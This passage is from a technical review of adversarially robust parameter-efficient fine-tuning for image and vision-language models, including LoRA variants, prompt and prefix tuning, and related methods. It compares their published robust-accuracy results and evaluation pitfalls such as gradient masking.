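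The method raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning Swin-B. Full fine-tuning gained the most robust accuracy, 6.2 points, which made it the best of the four again at 46.25%, ahead of LoRA at 44.37%. The three parameter-efficient methods gained 1.2 points on average.

The gains differ widely between datasets. Stanford Dogs accounts for about three-quarters of the average robust gain, which is 0.7 points without it. On that dataset, the second round of training barely mattered for full fine-tuning, which finished at 91.55% clean and 45.57% robust accuracy, compared with 91.55% and 45.45% for the head alone. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the backbone had probably trained on many of them already. On CUB200, a collection of 200 bird species, the method lowered the robust accuracy of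 all three small methods, with LoRA's falling from 29.65% to 26.77%. The head alone reached only 24.56% there and seems to have been a poor starting point.

The method also requires two rounds of adversarial training. A variant that takes less computation trains the first head on unaltered images. With LoRA, its robustness was lower than the full method's by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.03 points on Caltech256.

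### Whether an ordinary backbone can be enough

Hua and colleagues conclude that robust pretraining is necessary for parameter-efficient methods, but later results seem to contradict this. Yuan and colleagues nearly matched full fine-tuning using low-rank modules on ordinary ImageNet models, and Wang and colleagues did the same with sparse updates.

One possible explanation is the placement of the LoRA matrices. Hua and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks unchanged, although these hold about two-thirds of the weights in each ViT layer. The plain LoRA that Yuan and colleagues tested covers both the attention and feed-forward blocks at rank 32, which adds 4.72 million values, compared with roughly 0.6 million for the query and value matrices at rank 16.

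The results don't support this explanation well. On CIFAR-10, the two studies barely disagree. LoRA finished 2.8 points below full fine-tuning in the study by Hua and colleagues and 2.9 points below it in the study by Yuan and colleagues, where LoRA used about eight times as many values. Placement does matter by about a point, since Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.13% to 46.26% by extending LoRA further, to the patch embedding and the head.

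Training failed outright on Caltech256 when LoRA was applied to the ordinary ViT-B, with a clean accuracy of 1.01%, close to random guessing. If the module had only been too small, it should have learned the classes and remained easy to fool, as happened when only the head was trained (53.80% clean and 0.50% robust accuracy). With the same placement on the robust backbone, LoRA reached 75.22% clean accuracy. Bias tuning, which adjusts parameters in every block, failed in the same way on the ordinary Swin-B. Nobody seems to have tested both placements on Caltech256 from an ordinary model, which would settle the matter.

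Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) offer a more convincing explanation in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They found that an ordinary model trained against full-strength attacks from the start takes much longer to begin learning the task, and that longer delays go with worse final models. With an attack limit of 4/255 and 50 passes over the data, accuracy began to rise around the 10th pass on Caltech256, the 25th on photographs of car models and after the 30th on aircraft types.

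Their remedy is to raise the limit gradually. The first 12 passes use unaltered images, the limit then grows steadily until the 37th, and the remaining passes use the full limit. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on Caltech256 at 8/255.

| Ordinary backbone | Fixed limit | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 44.95% / 19.52% | 72.86% / 26.89% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 68.87% / 38.10% | 80.27% / 38.67% |
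| ViT-B, CLIP | 23.02% / 7.29% | 70.68% / 33.70% |

With the rising limit, the CLIP model overtook the ImageNet ViT-B. The poor CLIP results of Hua and colleagues may therefore be due more to the training schedule than to the pretraining data.

However, the schedule repaired clean accuracy much more than robustness. At 4/255 on Caltech256, the ordinary ViT-B with a rising limit had 41.69% robust accuracy, while a robust ViT-B with a fixed limit had 57.73%. On aircraft types, the figures were 13.20% and 43.30%. All these results come from full fine-tuning, and Ngnawé and colleagues list LoRA as an open question. If the same delay caused LoRA to collapse on Caltech256, a rising limit should prevent it, which one training run could test.

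Robust pretraining matters less the more a model is fine-tuned. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks 40 pretrained models on six small datasets by their accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images. Robust models took the top three places when only the head was trained, and again after five passes of full fine-tuning. After 50 passes, the best robust model ranked ninth, and first place went to a convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. The study did not include LoRA or similar modules, but training a small module on a frozen backbone is much closer to training only the head or fine-tuning briefly than to 50 passes of full fine-tuning.

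### What a robust backbone costs

ARES, an open-source robustness benchmark, publishes free adversarially trained versions of ViT-B, Swin-B and two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50. Hua et al. and Ngnawé et al. both used its models. But the selection of robust backbones is narrow. Only five of the 40 models in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* had robust pretraining. All five had at least 25 million weights and were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which may be a poor match for X-rays or satellite images.

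A free pretrained backbone can still increase the computation each task needs. The published ViT-B takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into 196 patches. Hua and colleagues enlarged the small CIFAR-10 images to fit, whereas Yuan and colleagues adjusted their ordinary model to the small images and processed only 64 patches. Processing 196 patches takes roughly three times as much computation per pass, in both training and use.

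For an operator who has to make a robust backbone, the closest published measurement comes from Yuan and colleagues. They adversarially fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B on all of ImageNet, which took 207 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, or 828 card-hours. Starting from random weights would presumably take longer. Full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took 11.17 hours on one such card, so the backbone used as many card-hours as about 74 CIFAR-10 tasks. Using three-step attacks, as the ARES models did, instead of ten-step ones would cut the backbone's computation to about a third, equivalent to around 27 tasks.

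The 828 card-hours add 83 card-hours per task when divided among ten tasks, which is hard to justify when full copies of ViT-B take so little space. They add less than three per task when divided among 300. Yuan and colleagues saved about that much per task by training a low-rank module instead of the full model, so with 300 tasks the time saved would roughly equal the time spent on the backbone, provided the tasks are about the size of CIFAR-10 and the images need no enlarging. The gain in robustness can justify the backbone with fewer tasks, particularly if they have few images, since modules on ordinary backbones did worst on such tasks.

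### A rule for choosing

1. If there is a published robust backbone of a suitable size, trained on similar images and with a perturbation limit close to the required one, use it.
2. For each task, train a head on unaltered images and compare its clean accuracy with that of ordinary full fine-tuning. If the two are about equal, adversarial training of the head alone is probably enough. If the head is several points behind, add a module such as LoRA inside the layers.
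3. If no robust backbone fits and there are fewer than a few dozen tasks, use an ordinary one. Try the module first on the task with the fewest images per class, and raise the perturbation limit gradually. Keep full copies for the tasks on which the module fails.
4. If no robust backbone fits and there are hundreds of tasks, pay for robust pretraining once. Between these numbers, the decision depends on how many of the tasks have too few images for a module on an ordinary backbone.

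## Robust prompts and prefixes for image models

The smallest task modules leave the backbone's weights unchanged and add trained vectors that it processes along with the image. They save the most storage, but the prefix modules discussed earlier lost about 15 points of robust accuracy. Another such module appeared robust, with a score of nearly 90%, but the score fell to about 1% once the attack accounted for the module.

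### What a prompt or a prefix adds

A vision transformer accepts a sequence of any length, so prompt tuning can place m trained vectors before the patch vectors at the input of the first layer. The attention blocks mix the trained vectors with the patch vectors, which lets them influence all later computation. If each trained vector has d values, the module stores md values.

Prefix tuning, which comes from work on text generation, adds m trained vectors of dimension d to each of the L layers, so it stores Lmd values. In each attention block, these vectors join the keys and values. The patches can attend to them, but the vectors produce no output of their own. On ViT-B, where d is 768 and L is 12, ten vectors take 7,680 values as a prompt and 92,160 as a prefix, not counting the classification head.

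An older kind of visual prompt is a single trained pattern that the user adds to the pixels of every image before classification. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tried to protect a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with such a pattern and found it ineffective against PGD attacks of various lengths. Its explanation is that one pattern shared by all images has too little capacity to learn a defence. On a robust backbone, the pattern has less of the defence to learn because it inherits the backbone's robustness, as Li, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting*.

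### How ADAPT trains a prefix

ADAPT, the method of Eskandar and colleagues, is adversarial training for prompts and prefixes on an ordinary backbone. Write f(φ, x) for the prediction that the frozen backbone makes for image x when the trained vectors φ are attached. The attack looks for

$$\delta_\phi=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\left(f(\phi,\,x+\delta),\,y\right)$$

so every gradient step passes through the backbone and the trained vectors together. One training step then goes as follows.

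1. Run PGD on a batch of images, using the gradient of the prompted model with its current vectors.
2. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered images.
3. Compute an adversarial loss on the attacked images.
4. Add the two, and update the trained vectors, the patch embedding and the head. The rest of the backbone stays fixed.

The total loss is

$$L_{\text{ADAPT}}=L\left(f(\phi,x),y\right)+\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

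where λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. That term has two versions. ADAPT-CE uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and asks for the correct label on the attacked image. ADAPT-KL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and asks for the same prediction on the attacked image as on the clean one.

Eskandar and colleagues train the patch embedding because an ordinary one passes the perturbation on, and prompts can't change how it does so because they enter the model only after it. Their embedding has about 590,000 values because it uses 16-by-16 colour patches (16 × 16 × 3 × 768). The 4-by-4 patches that other studies use for CIFAR-10 need only 37,000 values. A prefix module with the smaller embedding would therefore have about 270,000 values instead of 820,000, though nobody seems to have tested one.

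### A high score from the wrong gradient

Before testing ADAPT, Eskandar and colleagues combined prompts and prefixes with two established defences, standard adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. In these baselines, the attack followed the gradient of the frozen ViT without the trained vectors.

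On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained prompts reached 87.62% accuracy under a conventional ten-step PGD attack that ignored the prompt, but only 1.15% when the attack computed its gradient through the prompted model. The same change in attack reduced accuracy from 89.65% to 3.17% for prefixes trained jointly with the patch embedding using TRADES.

In the conventional results, the prompts scored 78.92% under a single-step attack but 87.62% under a ten-step attack, and the other baselines showed the same pattern. The ten-step attack should do at least as much damage, since it can correct its direction along the way. Its doing less is a known symptom of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients weaken the attack and make a model look more robust than it is. The usual causes are vanishing or exploding gradients, gradients that vary at random, and "shattered" gradients, which point in a useless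 direction. Eskandar and colleagues diagnose shattered gradients here.

The diagnosis of shattered gradients fits only loosely. The prompted model's own gradients were useful, since an attack that followed them succeeded on almost every image. The conventional attack was weaker because it followed the gradients of the bare backbone, in effect making perturbations for one network and trying them on another. Single-step perturbations often transfer between networks better than multi-step ones, because the later steps fit details of the network used to compute them. This could explain the reversal without any shattering.

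Under either reading, attacking the shared backbone without the task's prefix gives a high but meaningless robustness score. This happens when someone passes only the backbone to the attack software, or computes attacked images once on the backbone and reuses them for every task. Reusing the images is tempting when a hundred tasks share the backbone, because it saves computation.

### What ADAPT achieves

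The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for ViT-B under attacks that take the trained vectors into account. The CW version of the attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, replaces the usual loss with the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

| Method | Values trained | Clean | PGD-10 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, standard adversarial training | 820,000 | 94.84% | 3.04% | 0.67% | 1.7% |
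| Prefix, TRADES | 820,000 | 92.64% | 3.17% | 1.85% | 4.2% |
| ADAPT-CE | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% | 35.94% | 19.90% |
| ADAPT-KL | 820,000 | 68.43% | 40.21% | 35.9% | 18.05% |
| Full fine-tuning, standard adversarial training | 86 million | 82.42% | 53.41% | 46.67% | 34.77% |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 86 million | 84.02% | 54.19% | 47.45% | 36.48% |

The abstract describes ADAPT's robust accuracy of about 40% as competitive, with about 1% as many trained values as full fine-tuning. That is defensible under PGD-10, where ADAPT-CE keeps 72% of the robust accuracy of standard full fine-tuning, but less so under AutoAttack, where it keeps only 57%. From CW to AutoAttack, robust accuracy falls by 16 and 18 points for the two ADAPT prefix models and by 12 and 11 points for the two fully fine-tuned models, so some gradient masking may remain in the prefix models.

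The AutoAttack column, however, has its own problems. The TRADES prefixes score higher under AutoAttack than under CW, although AutoAttack is a strong ensemble and should normally find at least as many successful perturbations as CW. Full fine-tuning also scores far lower than the 48.26% that Yuan and colleagues measured for a model with nearly the same clean and PGD accuracy. Eskandar and colleagues don't state the perturbation limit or the value of λ, so the cause is hard to trace. The column is more useful for comparing rows than for its absolute numbers.

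A larger backbone hardly narrows the gap. Under PGD-10, ADAPT-KL's accuracy was 15.6 points below that of full fine-tuning with TRADES on ViT-S, 14.0 points below on ViT-B and 13.5 points below on ViT-L. The ViT-L module has 1.4 million values for a model of 307 million, so the proportion of trained values falls to less than half a per cent while the gap stays about the same. An operator who has already accepted that gap therefore has a reason to choose the larger backbone. The better version of ADAPT also trailed full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, with 22.15% against 32.89%, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 37.61% against 53.4%.

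In ADAPT-CE's results on CIFAR-10, the parts of the module contribute very unequally relative to their size. Every version also trains a head.

| Trained parts | Values | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 19,000 | 44.72% | 15.24% |
| Prefix | 230,000 | 67.45% | 26.75% |
| Prompt and patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80% | 29.44% |
| Prefix and patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% |

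Retraining the patch embedding raises the prefix's score by 11.5 points. Leaving it out would only reduce the storage for a hundred tasks from 0.67 GB to about 0.44 GB, so retraining it is worth the extra storage under almost any storage limit.

Prefixes also have many more values than prompts, so their advantage might come from size alone. To check this, Eskandar and colleagues spread 96 trained vectors over different numbers of layers, always starting from the first. Every version had 81,000 values, including the head.

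| Layers with trained vectors | Vectors per layer | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 27.33% | 18.34% |
| 2 | 48 | 32.74% | 21.07% |
| 4 | 24 | 40.03% | 24.83% |
| 6 | 16 | 40.78% | 25.49% |
| 8 | 12 | 41.14% | 25.68% |
| 12 | 8 | 40.24% | 25.17% |

Where the vectors are placed clearly matters. Vectors inside the layers alter the feature extractor itself, while a prompt at the input only gives the same vulnerable extractor a longer sequence to process. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first four layers, and the last four add nothing. With this number of vectors, a module covering the first four layers would do about as well as one covering all twelve.

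### Correct attack or new loss

ADAPT both computed the attack through the trained vectors and used its own loss. The study includes no run with only one of these changes.

The baselines are weaker than their names suggest. Standard adversarial training attacks the complete model, including the added module. These baselines attack only the backbone, so their failure provides little evidence about whether existing defences work with prompts.

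Comparing the losses suggests that the attack accounts for most of the gain. ADAPT-KL has the same two terms as TRADES, an ordinary loss on clean images and a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Apart from the weighting and some details of how the attack searches, ADAPT-KL differs only in attacking the prompted model. That raised robust accuracy from 3.17% to 40.21%. The ADAPT-CE loss adds one term to standard adversarial training, for accuracy on clean images. Such a term usually improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness somewhat, so it is unlikely to explain a 35-point gain in robust accuracy.

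A separate result from Hua and colleagues supports this. Their prompt tuning also puts vectors in every layer but uses ordinary adversarial training through the whole model, and it reached 31.40% on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ViT-B. The two versions of ADAPT reached 26.75% and 29.25% with a prefix and no patch embedding. The gap of a few points means little because the setups differ in image size and training details, but ordinary adversarial training clearly did not collapse to 1%. Someone who wants a robust prefix can start with the standard loss, provided that the attack includes the prefix, and add the clean term if clean accuracy is too low.

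### Text prompts for CLIP-type models

CLIP-type models allow a still smaller module. They have one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image, the model turns each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. Text prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with trained vectors and freezes both encoders. Each trained vector has 512 values in the common versions of CLIP, or 2 KB, so one-vector modules for a hundred tasks would take about 0.2 MB.

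Tuning the text can add only limited robustness because it leaves the image encoder, and therefore the image features, unchanged. It changes only the encoded sentences, which act as the weights of a classification head. Hua and colleagues got less than 5% robust accuracy when they trained a head on an ordinary backbone.

*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reported large gains on ordinary CLIP models. Its method, AdvPT, attacks every training image once, with ten PGD steps and a limit of 8/255, and stores the resulting image vectors. It then trains 32 text vectors to match the stored vectors to the right classes, without running the image encoder again during training. With ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with 16-by-16 patches, accuracy under a 40-step attack with a limit of 16/255 rose from 6.4% to 37.4% on a dataset of flower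 species and from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet.

These gains depend on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has both encoders but doesn't know about the prompt tuning. Their 40-step attack pushes an image's vector away from its original position without targeting a class boundary, and AdvPT trained on vectors from the same kind of attack. Under AutoAttack, which targets the match between image and text, AdvPT scored between 3.3% and 29.5% across eight datasets and two model sizes, even though the attacker still lacked the trained prompt. An attacker who had the prompt could target the real class boundaries, and the head-only results suggest that little robustness would be left.

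AdvPT combined with a defence that randomly rescales the image scored 87.5% on flower images under attack, while AdvPT alone scored 87.6% on clean ones. An attack that lowers accuracy this little was probably poorly targeted, and this one was not adapted to either defence.

APT, introduced in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024), avoids both weaknesses. It starts from an image encoder already adversarially trained with TeCoA, and it generates attacks using the current prompt at every training step. The attack has three steps in training and 100 in testing, with perturbation limits of 1/255 and 4/255. The training sets have 1, 4 or 16 examples per class, or all the available images (100 per class for ImageNet).

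On average across 11 datasets, a single trained vector raised clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 over hand-written prompts at the 4/255 limit. In the best setting, the gains were 26.4 and 16.7 points. Sharing vectors across all classes works better with few examples, while using separate vectors for each class works better with many. Separate vectors undo much of the saving, because sixteen for each of a hundred classes would take 819,200 values, about as many as ADAPT's whole module.

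Li and colleagues also measured how much the attacker gains from knowing the prompt. They classified images with six fixed prompts, two of them random strings, and tested each prompt against attacks made with all six. The strongest attack nearly always used the same prompt as the classifier, and in the one exception the difference was 0.06 points. Attacking with a different prompt overstated robust accuracy by at most 3.3 points, far less than the 86 points in the prefix experiment, probably because a text prompt doesn't change how the model turns pixels into an image vector. But these prompts were untrained, and training against one fixed attack could widen the gap.

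Their comparison of training attacks keeps the loss the same and changes only the attack, which is close to the run missing from the ADAPT study. Prompts trained on perturbations made with the fixed sentence "a photo of a" plus the class name were much less robust than prompts trained on perturbations made with the current prompt. Perturbing the text as well brought no further benefit. AdvPT's stored image vectors are an even more rigid version of the fixed attack, so using them saves computation but is also likely to weaken the method.

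### Prompts in both encoders, and unseen classes

Later methods also train vectors in the image encoder, which lets them change the image features. FAP (*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou et al., 2024) trains these vectors with a loss that keeps the image and text representations consistent under attack. Zhou and colleagues claim in the abstract that it matches the best robustness on unseen tasks with 1% of the training data. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) also puts prompts in both encoders, and guides training with a frozen copy of the original CLIP to limit overfitting. *MoAPT* (2025) trains a mixture of prompts instead of one.

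Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *Learning What Not to Learn*. They divided the classes of each of 11 datasets into two groups, trained on 16 images per class from one group, and tested on both with a 100-step attack at 4/255. (They also named their own method ADAPT. It has no connection with the prefix method, and the table lists it as decoy prompts.)

| Method | Trained classes, clean | Trained classes, robust | Unseen classes, clean | Unseen classes, robust |
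|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-written prompt | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| APT | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
| Decoy prompts, text only | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| FAP | 58.00% | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% |
| Decoy prompts, both encoders | 56.82% | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% |

On the trained classes, every prompt-tuning method adds about 13 points of robust accuracy to the same robust encoder. On unseen classes, APT does worse than the untuned encoder. The worst case is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where APT reached 54.81% on trained classes but only 5.33% on unseen ones, where the hand-written prompt reached 22.36%. Gains are also much smaller with very small training sets. With one example per class, APT improved on TeCoA by only about one point on average.

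Chen and colleagues found that the robust loss on unseen classes rises as training continues, while the loss on trained classes stays level. They attribute this to shortcuts, which are features that defeat the training attack on the trained classes but are unrelated to what the images show. They train extra decoy prompts to pick up these shortcuts, then add a penalty when the real prompt points in the same direction as a decoy. Another term holds the real prompt close to the hand-written one. They keep only the real prompt after training, so the module doesn't grow.

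Removing the penalty that separates the two prompts lowers robust accuracy on unseen classes from 15.65% to 13.16%, while removing instead the term that keeps the prompt near the hand-written one lowers it to 12.54%. Keeping the prompt near the hand-written one is therefore the simpler idea and contributes at least as much as the decoys.

Under AutoAttack, the best of these methods scored 13.79% on unseen classes, and the untuned encoder scored 13.18%. These averages appear to divide the total over ten datasets by eleven, so the true figures are probably about a tenth higher, with the same ranking. Tuned prompts improve robustness on the classes they were trained on but add almost nothing on others. It therefore makes sense to use separate prompts for each task, since prompts this small take up very little storage.

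*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger improvement, with 58.42% robust accuracy on ImageNet compared with 22.33% for FAP. On a dataset of pet breeds, its model scored 81.68% under attack and 85.04% on clean images, while FAP scored 43.85% and 80.02%. FAP stayed below 14% on ImageNet in tests by Chen and colleagues, so the settings must differ. Losing only three points under attack means either that the defence is a breakthrough or that the attack was weak. The prompts that fell from 87.62% to 1.15% had looked just as good, so this result needs an independent test, with an attack through the complete prompted model, before anyone relies on it.

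## Low-rank and sparse weight updates

Low-rank and sparse updates change the backbone's weights, whereas prompts and prefixes give a frozen backbone extra vectors to process. A low-rank update, such as LoRA, stores the change compactly as the product of two thin matrices, and a sparse update stores it as a list of individual weights with their new values. On an ordinary backbone, both kinds of update have come within two points of full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where the ADAPT prefixes fell about 15 points short.

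### The LoRA update

A transformer layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning adds a change ΔW that has as many entries as W itself. LoRA freezes W and allows only changes of the form

$$W+\Delta W=W+BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the layer's output.

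A query matrix in ViT-B is 768 by 768 and has 589,824 weights. At rank 32, B and A have 24,576 values each, or 49,152 together, a twelfth of the full matrix. The reduction is larger for the feed-forward matrices, which are 768 by 3,072. Each has 2,359,296 weights, and its LoRA module has 122,880 values, about 5% as many. Yuan and colleagues tested plain LoRA on the query, key and value matrices and both feed-forward matrices. That makes 3 × 49,152 + 2 × 122,880 = 393,216 values per layer and 4.72 million for the 12 layers, which matches their published count.

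Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the pretrained model behaves as before. This start has a consequence for the learning rate. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent would change W by −ηG in its first step. In LoRA, the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero at the start, so only B moves. The resulting change is

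$$\Delta W=-\eta\,G A^{\top}A$$

The factor AᵀA removes the part of the gradient outside the 32 input directions spanned by A's random rows, and scales the rest by the size of A's entries, which are usually small. A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning can therefore be much too low for LoRA. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA.

After training, an operator can add BA to W and run the result as an ordinary network. The sum is a full-sized set of weights for that task, so an operator serving many tasks from one backbone in memory would normally keep BA separate.

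### FullLoRA's extra normalisation

Yuan and colleagues developed FullLoRA after comparing two ViT-B models, one trained normally on CIFAR-10 and one adversarially. They averaged the absolute values of each kind of parameter in each layer. The scales and offsets of the layer normalisations, which plain LoRA leaves frozen, were particularly different between the two models.

A low-rank module cannot easily make up for this. Layer normalisation multiplies each of the 768 standardised inputs by its own scale. If adversarial training would change those scales by Δγ, the equivalent change to the next weight matrix, W, is W·diag(Δγ), where diag(Δγ) is a matrix with the changes along its diagonal. This change is described by only 768 numbers, but its rank is generally far above 32, so BA can only approximate it.

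FullLoRA puts a new trainable normalisation in front of the thin matrices:

$$h=Wx+BA\left(\alpha\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input x, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the module trains α and β along with A and B.

The new normalisation doesn't remove the mismatch. It rescales only the low-rank branch's input, BA·diag(α) still has a rank of at most 32, and Wx still uses the old scales. The branch does gain a constant offset, BAβ, and an input of steady size, which may simply make it easier to train. The obvious alternative is to train the backbone's existing normalisations together with plain LoRA, for about 40,000 extra values, but Yuan and colleagues report no such run. They do show that FullLoRA's parameters end up closer to those of the fully fine-tuned model than LoRA's do, but for that comparison they merged the new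 scales and offsets into the backbone's own normalisations, whereas the network applies them only in the low-rank branch.

The extra normalisation also rules out adding BA to W after training, because μ and σ change with every input. This matters little when the backbone is shared.

### Where the modules go

Besides the attention and feed-forward blocks, FullLoRA places modules on the patch embedding and the classification head. Yuan and colleagues tested each addition with ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at rank 32.

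| What adversarial training updates | Values trained | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 4.72 million | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| LoRA and head module | 4.74 million | 84.36% | 45.59% |
| LoRA and patch-embedding module | 4.74 million | 84.21% | 45.67% |
| LoRA and both modules | 4.77 million | 85.55% | 46.26% |
| FullLoRA | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% |

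Over five runs, FullLoRA averaged 46.97%.

The two additional modules use 50,000 values and add 1.1 points. Doubling FullLoRA's rank from 16 to 32 adds the same amount but takes 2.4 million values. When storage is tight, covering every part of the network is therefore a much more efficient way to gain robustness than raising the rank.

The head module is an odd choice because training the head directly would take less space. A head for ten classes has 7,680 weights, whereas a rank-32 module for it has about 25,000 values. Plain LoRA's count of 4.72 million does not include a trained head. If that baseline kept a randomly initialised head frozen, part of FullLoRA's advantage comes from fixing an avoidable weakness in the baseline, though the table suggests that this is worth only about half a point.

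In the earlier storage comparison, FullLoRA's scores ranged from 45.10% at rank 8 to 47.12% at rank 64. At rank 8, with 1.27 million values, it matches plain LoRA with 4.72 million. Clean accuracy rises from 84.52% at rank 8 to 87.12% at rank 32, then slips to 86.82% at rank 64. There is little reason to go above rank 32 on this dataset.

### How much robustness FullLoRA keeps

The next table shows ViT-B's robust accuracy under AutoAttack on all five datasets Yuan and colleagues used. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of downsized photographs.

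| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26% | 45.13% | 46.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49% | 22.53% | 25.80% |
| TinyImageNet | 22.07% | 18.42% | 20.80% |
| Imagenette | 67.60% | 60.00% | 64.02% |
| ImageNet | 47.39% | 42.32% | 45.17% |

FullLoRA's robust accuracy is 1.3 to 3.6 points lower than that of full fine-tuning. The largest gap, on Imagenette, is also the least certain, because it amounts to about 18 images in a test set of only 500. FullLoRA's clean accuracy is at least as high as that of full fine-tuning on every dataset, and more than four points higher on CIFAR-10. Clean and robust accuracy usually trade off against each other, so a loss function that put more weight on robustness might close some of the gap.

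Changing the loss to MART, which gives misclassified examples more weight, didn't close the gap between full fine-tuning and FullLoRA. On CIFAR-10, MART raised full fine-tuning to 49.02% and FullLoRA to 47.66%, about 0.7 points each. Yuan and colleagues also ran ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. FullLoRA kept 59.46% accuracy under ZOO and 51.50% under PGD-20. If the module had been masking its gradients, ZOO might well have lowered accuracy more than PGD-20 did.

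Much smaller updates do far worse if they change only one part of the model. Training the normalisations or the patch embedding alone recovered less than half of the robustness of full fine-tuning on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On Imagenette, training the normalisations reached 27.60% and training the patch embedding reached 24.80%. Changing the normalisations is not enough, even though they may differ conspicuously between ordinary and robust models.

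These failures seem to stem less from the small number of trained values than from the inability to alter weights throughout the network. Yuan and colleagues also tested Aurora, which uses a few shared vectors to represent changes to many weight matrices at once. Aurora trained only 90,000 values, about twice as many as either of the narrow updates, and reached 39.87% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. UniPELT, which combines several kinds of module, trained 11.42 million values and reached 44.63%, slightly less than plain LoRA.

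Although one study uses it only as a baseline, Aurora is a good candidate when storage is the main constraint. Each module takes 0.36 MB, so a hundred would add just 36 MB to a 344 MB backbone. Aurora kept 41.85% accuracy under PGD-20, whereas the better-balanced ADAPT prefix kept 38.27% under the weaker PGD-10 with nine times as many values, though the two studies used different settings, so this isn't a clean comparison. Aurora also scored 10 points lower than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and 16 points lower on Imagenette, and it took slightly longer to train than the full model.

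### Low-rank modules for vision-language models

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to BLIP, a vision-language model with 223 million weights. The task is retrieval, which means finding the caption for a given image or video, and the reverse. The paper measures recall, the share of relevant items that appear among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, and averages it over these three cut-offs and both directions. This average isn't comparable with classification accuracy.

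Their method, AdvLoRA, differs from LoRA mainly in how it sets the thin matrices before training.

1. Group the columns of the pretrained matrix W into r clusters. The cluster centres form one thin matrix, and the distances from each column to the centres form the other.
2. Adjust both matrices until their product is as close to W as possible.
3. Multiply the product by a trainable number, add it to the frozen W, and begin adversarial training.

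The module therefore starts from directions already present in the pretrained weights, whereas LoRA starts from random ones. On the video dataset DiDeMo, recall under attack was 54.22% with plain LoRA. Clustering raised it to 55.83%, the adjustment to 57.53% and the trainable multiplier to 58.01%. Clustering may not be necessary, since the singular value decomposition gives the closest low-rank product directly, but Ji and colleagues don't compare the two.

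The next table gives recall under a three-step attack after adversarial training. UniAdapter, an adapter for models of this kind, has 19.5 million trained parameters, while LoRA and AdvLoRA have 2.8 million each.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | UniAdapter | AdvLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO (images) | 73.65% | 57.71% | 66.40% | 76.12% |
| Flickr30K (images) | 76.02% | 76.82% | 78.42% | 78.75% |
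| MSR-VTT (videos) | 39.90% | 38.83% | 59.50% | 62.28% |
| DiDeMo (videos) | 50.25% | 54.22% | 57.92% | 58.06% |

AdvLoRA scores best on every dataset, and its module takes up about 11 MB, compared with 892 MB for a full model copy. But its lead over UniAdapter is negligible on two of the datasets, and the weaker baselines look undertrained. On MSCOCO, LoRA scored 58.44% under attack after ordinary training, and adversarial training did not improve that score.

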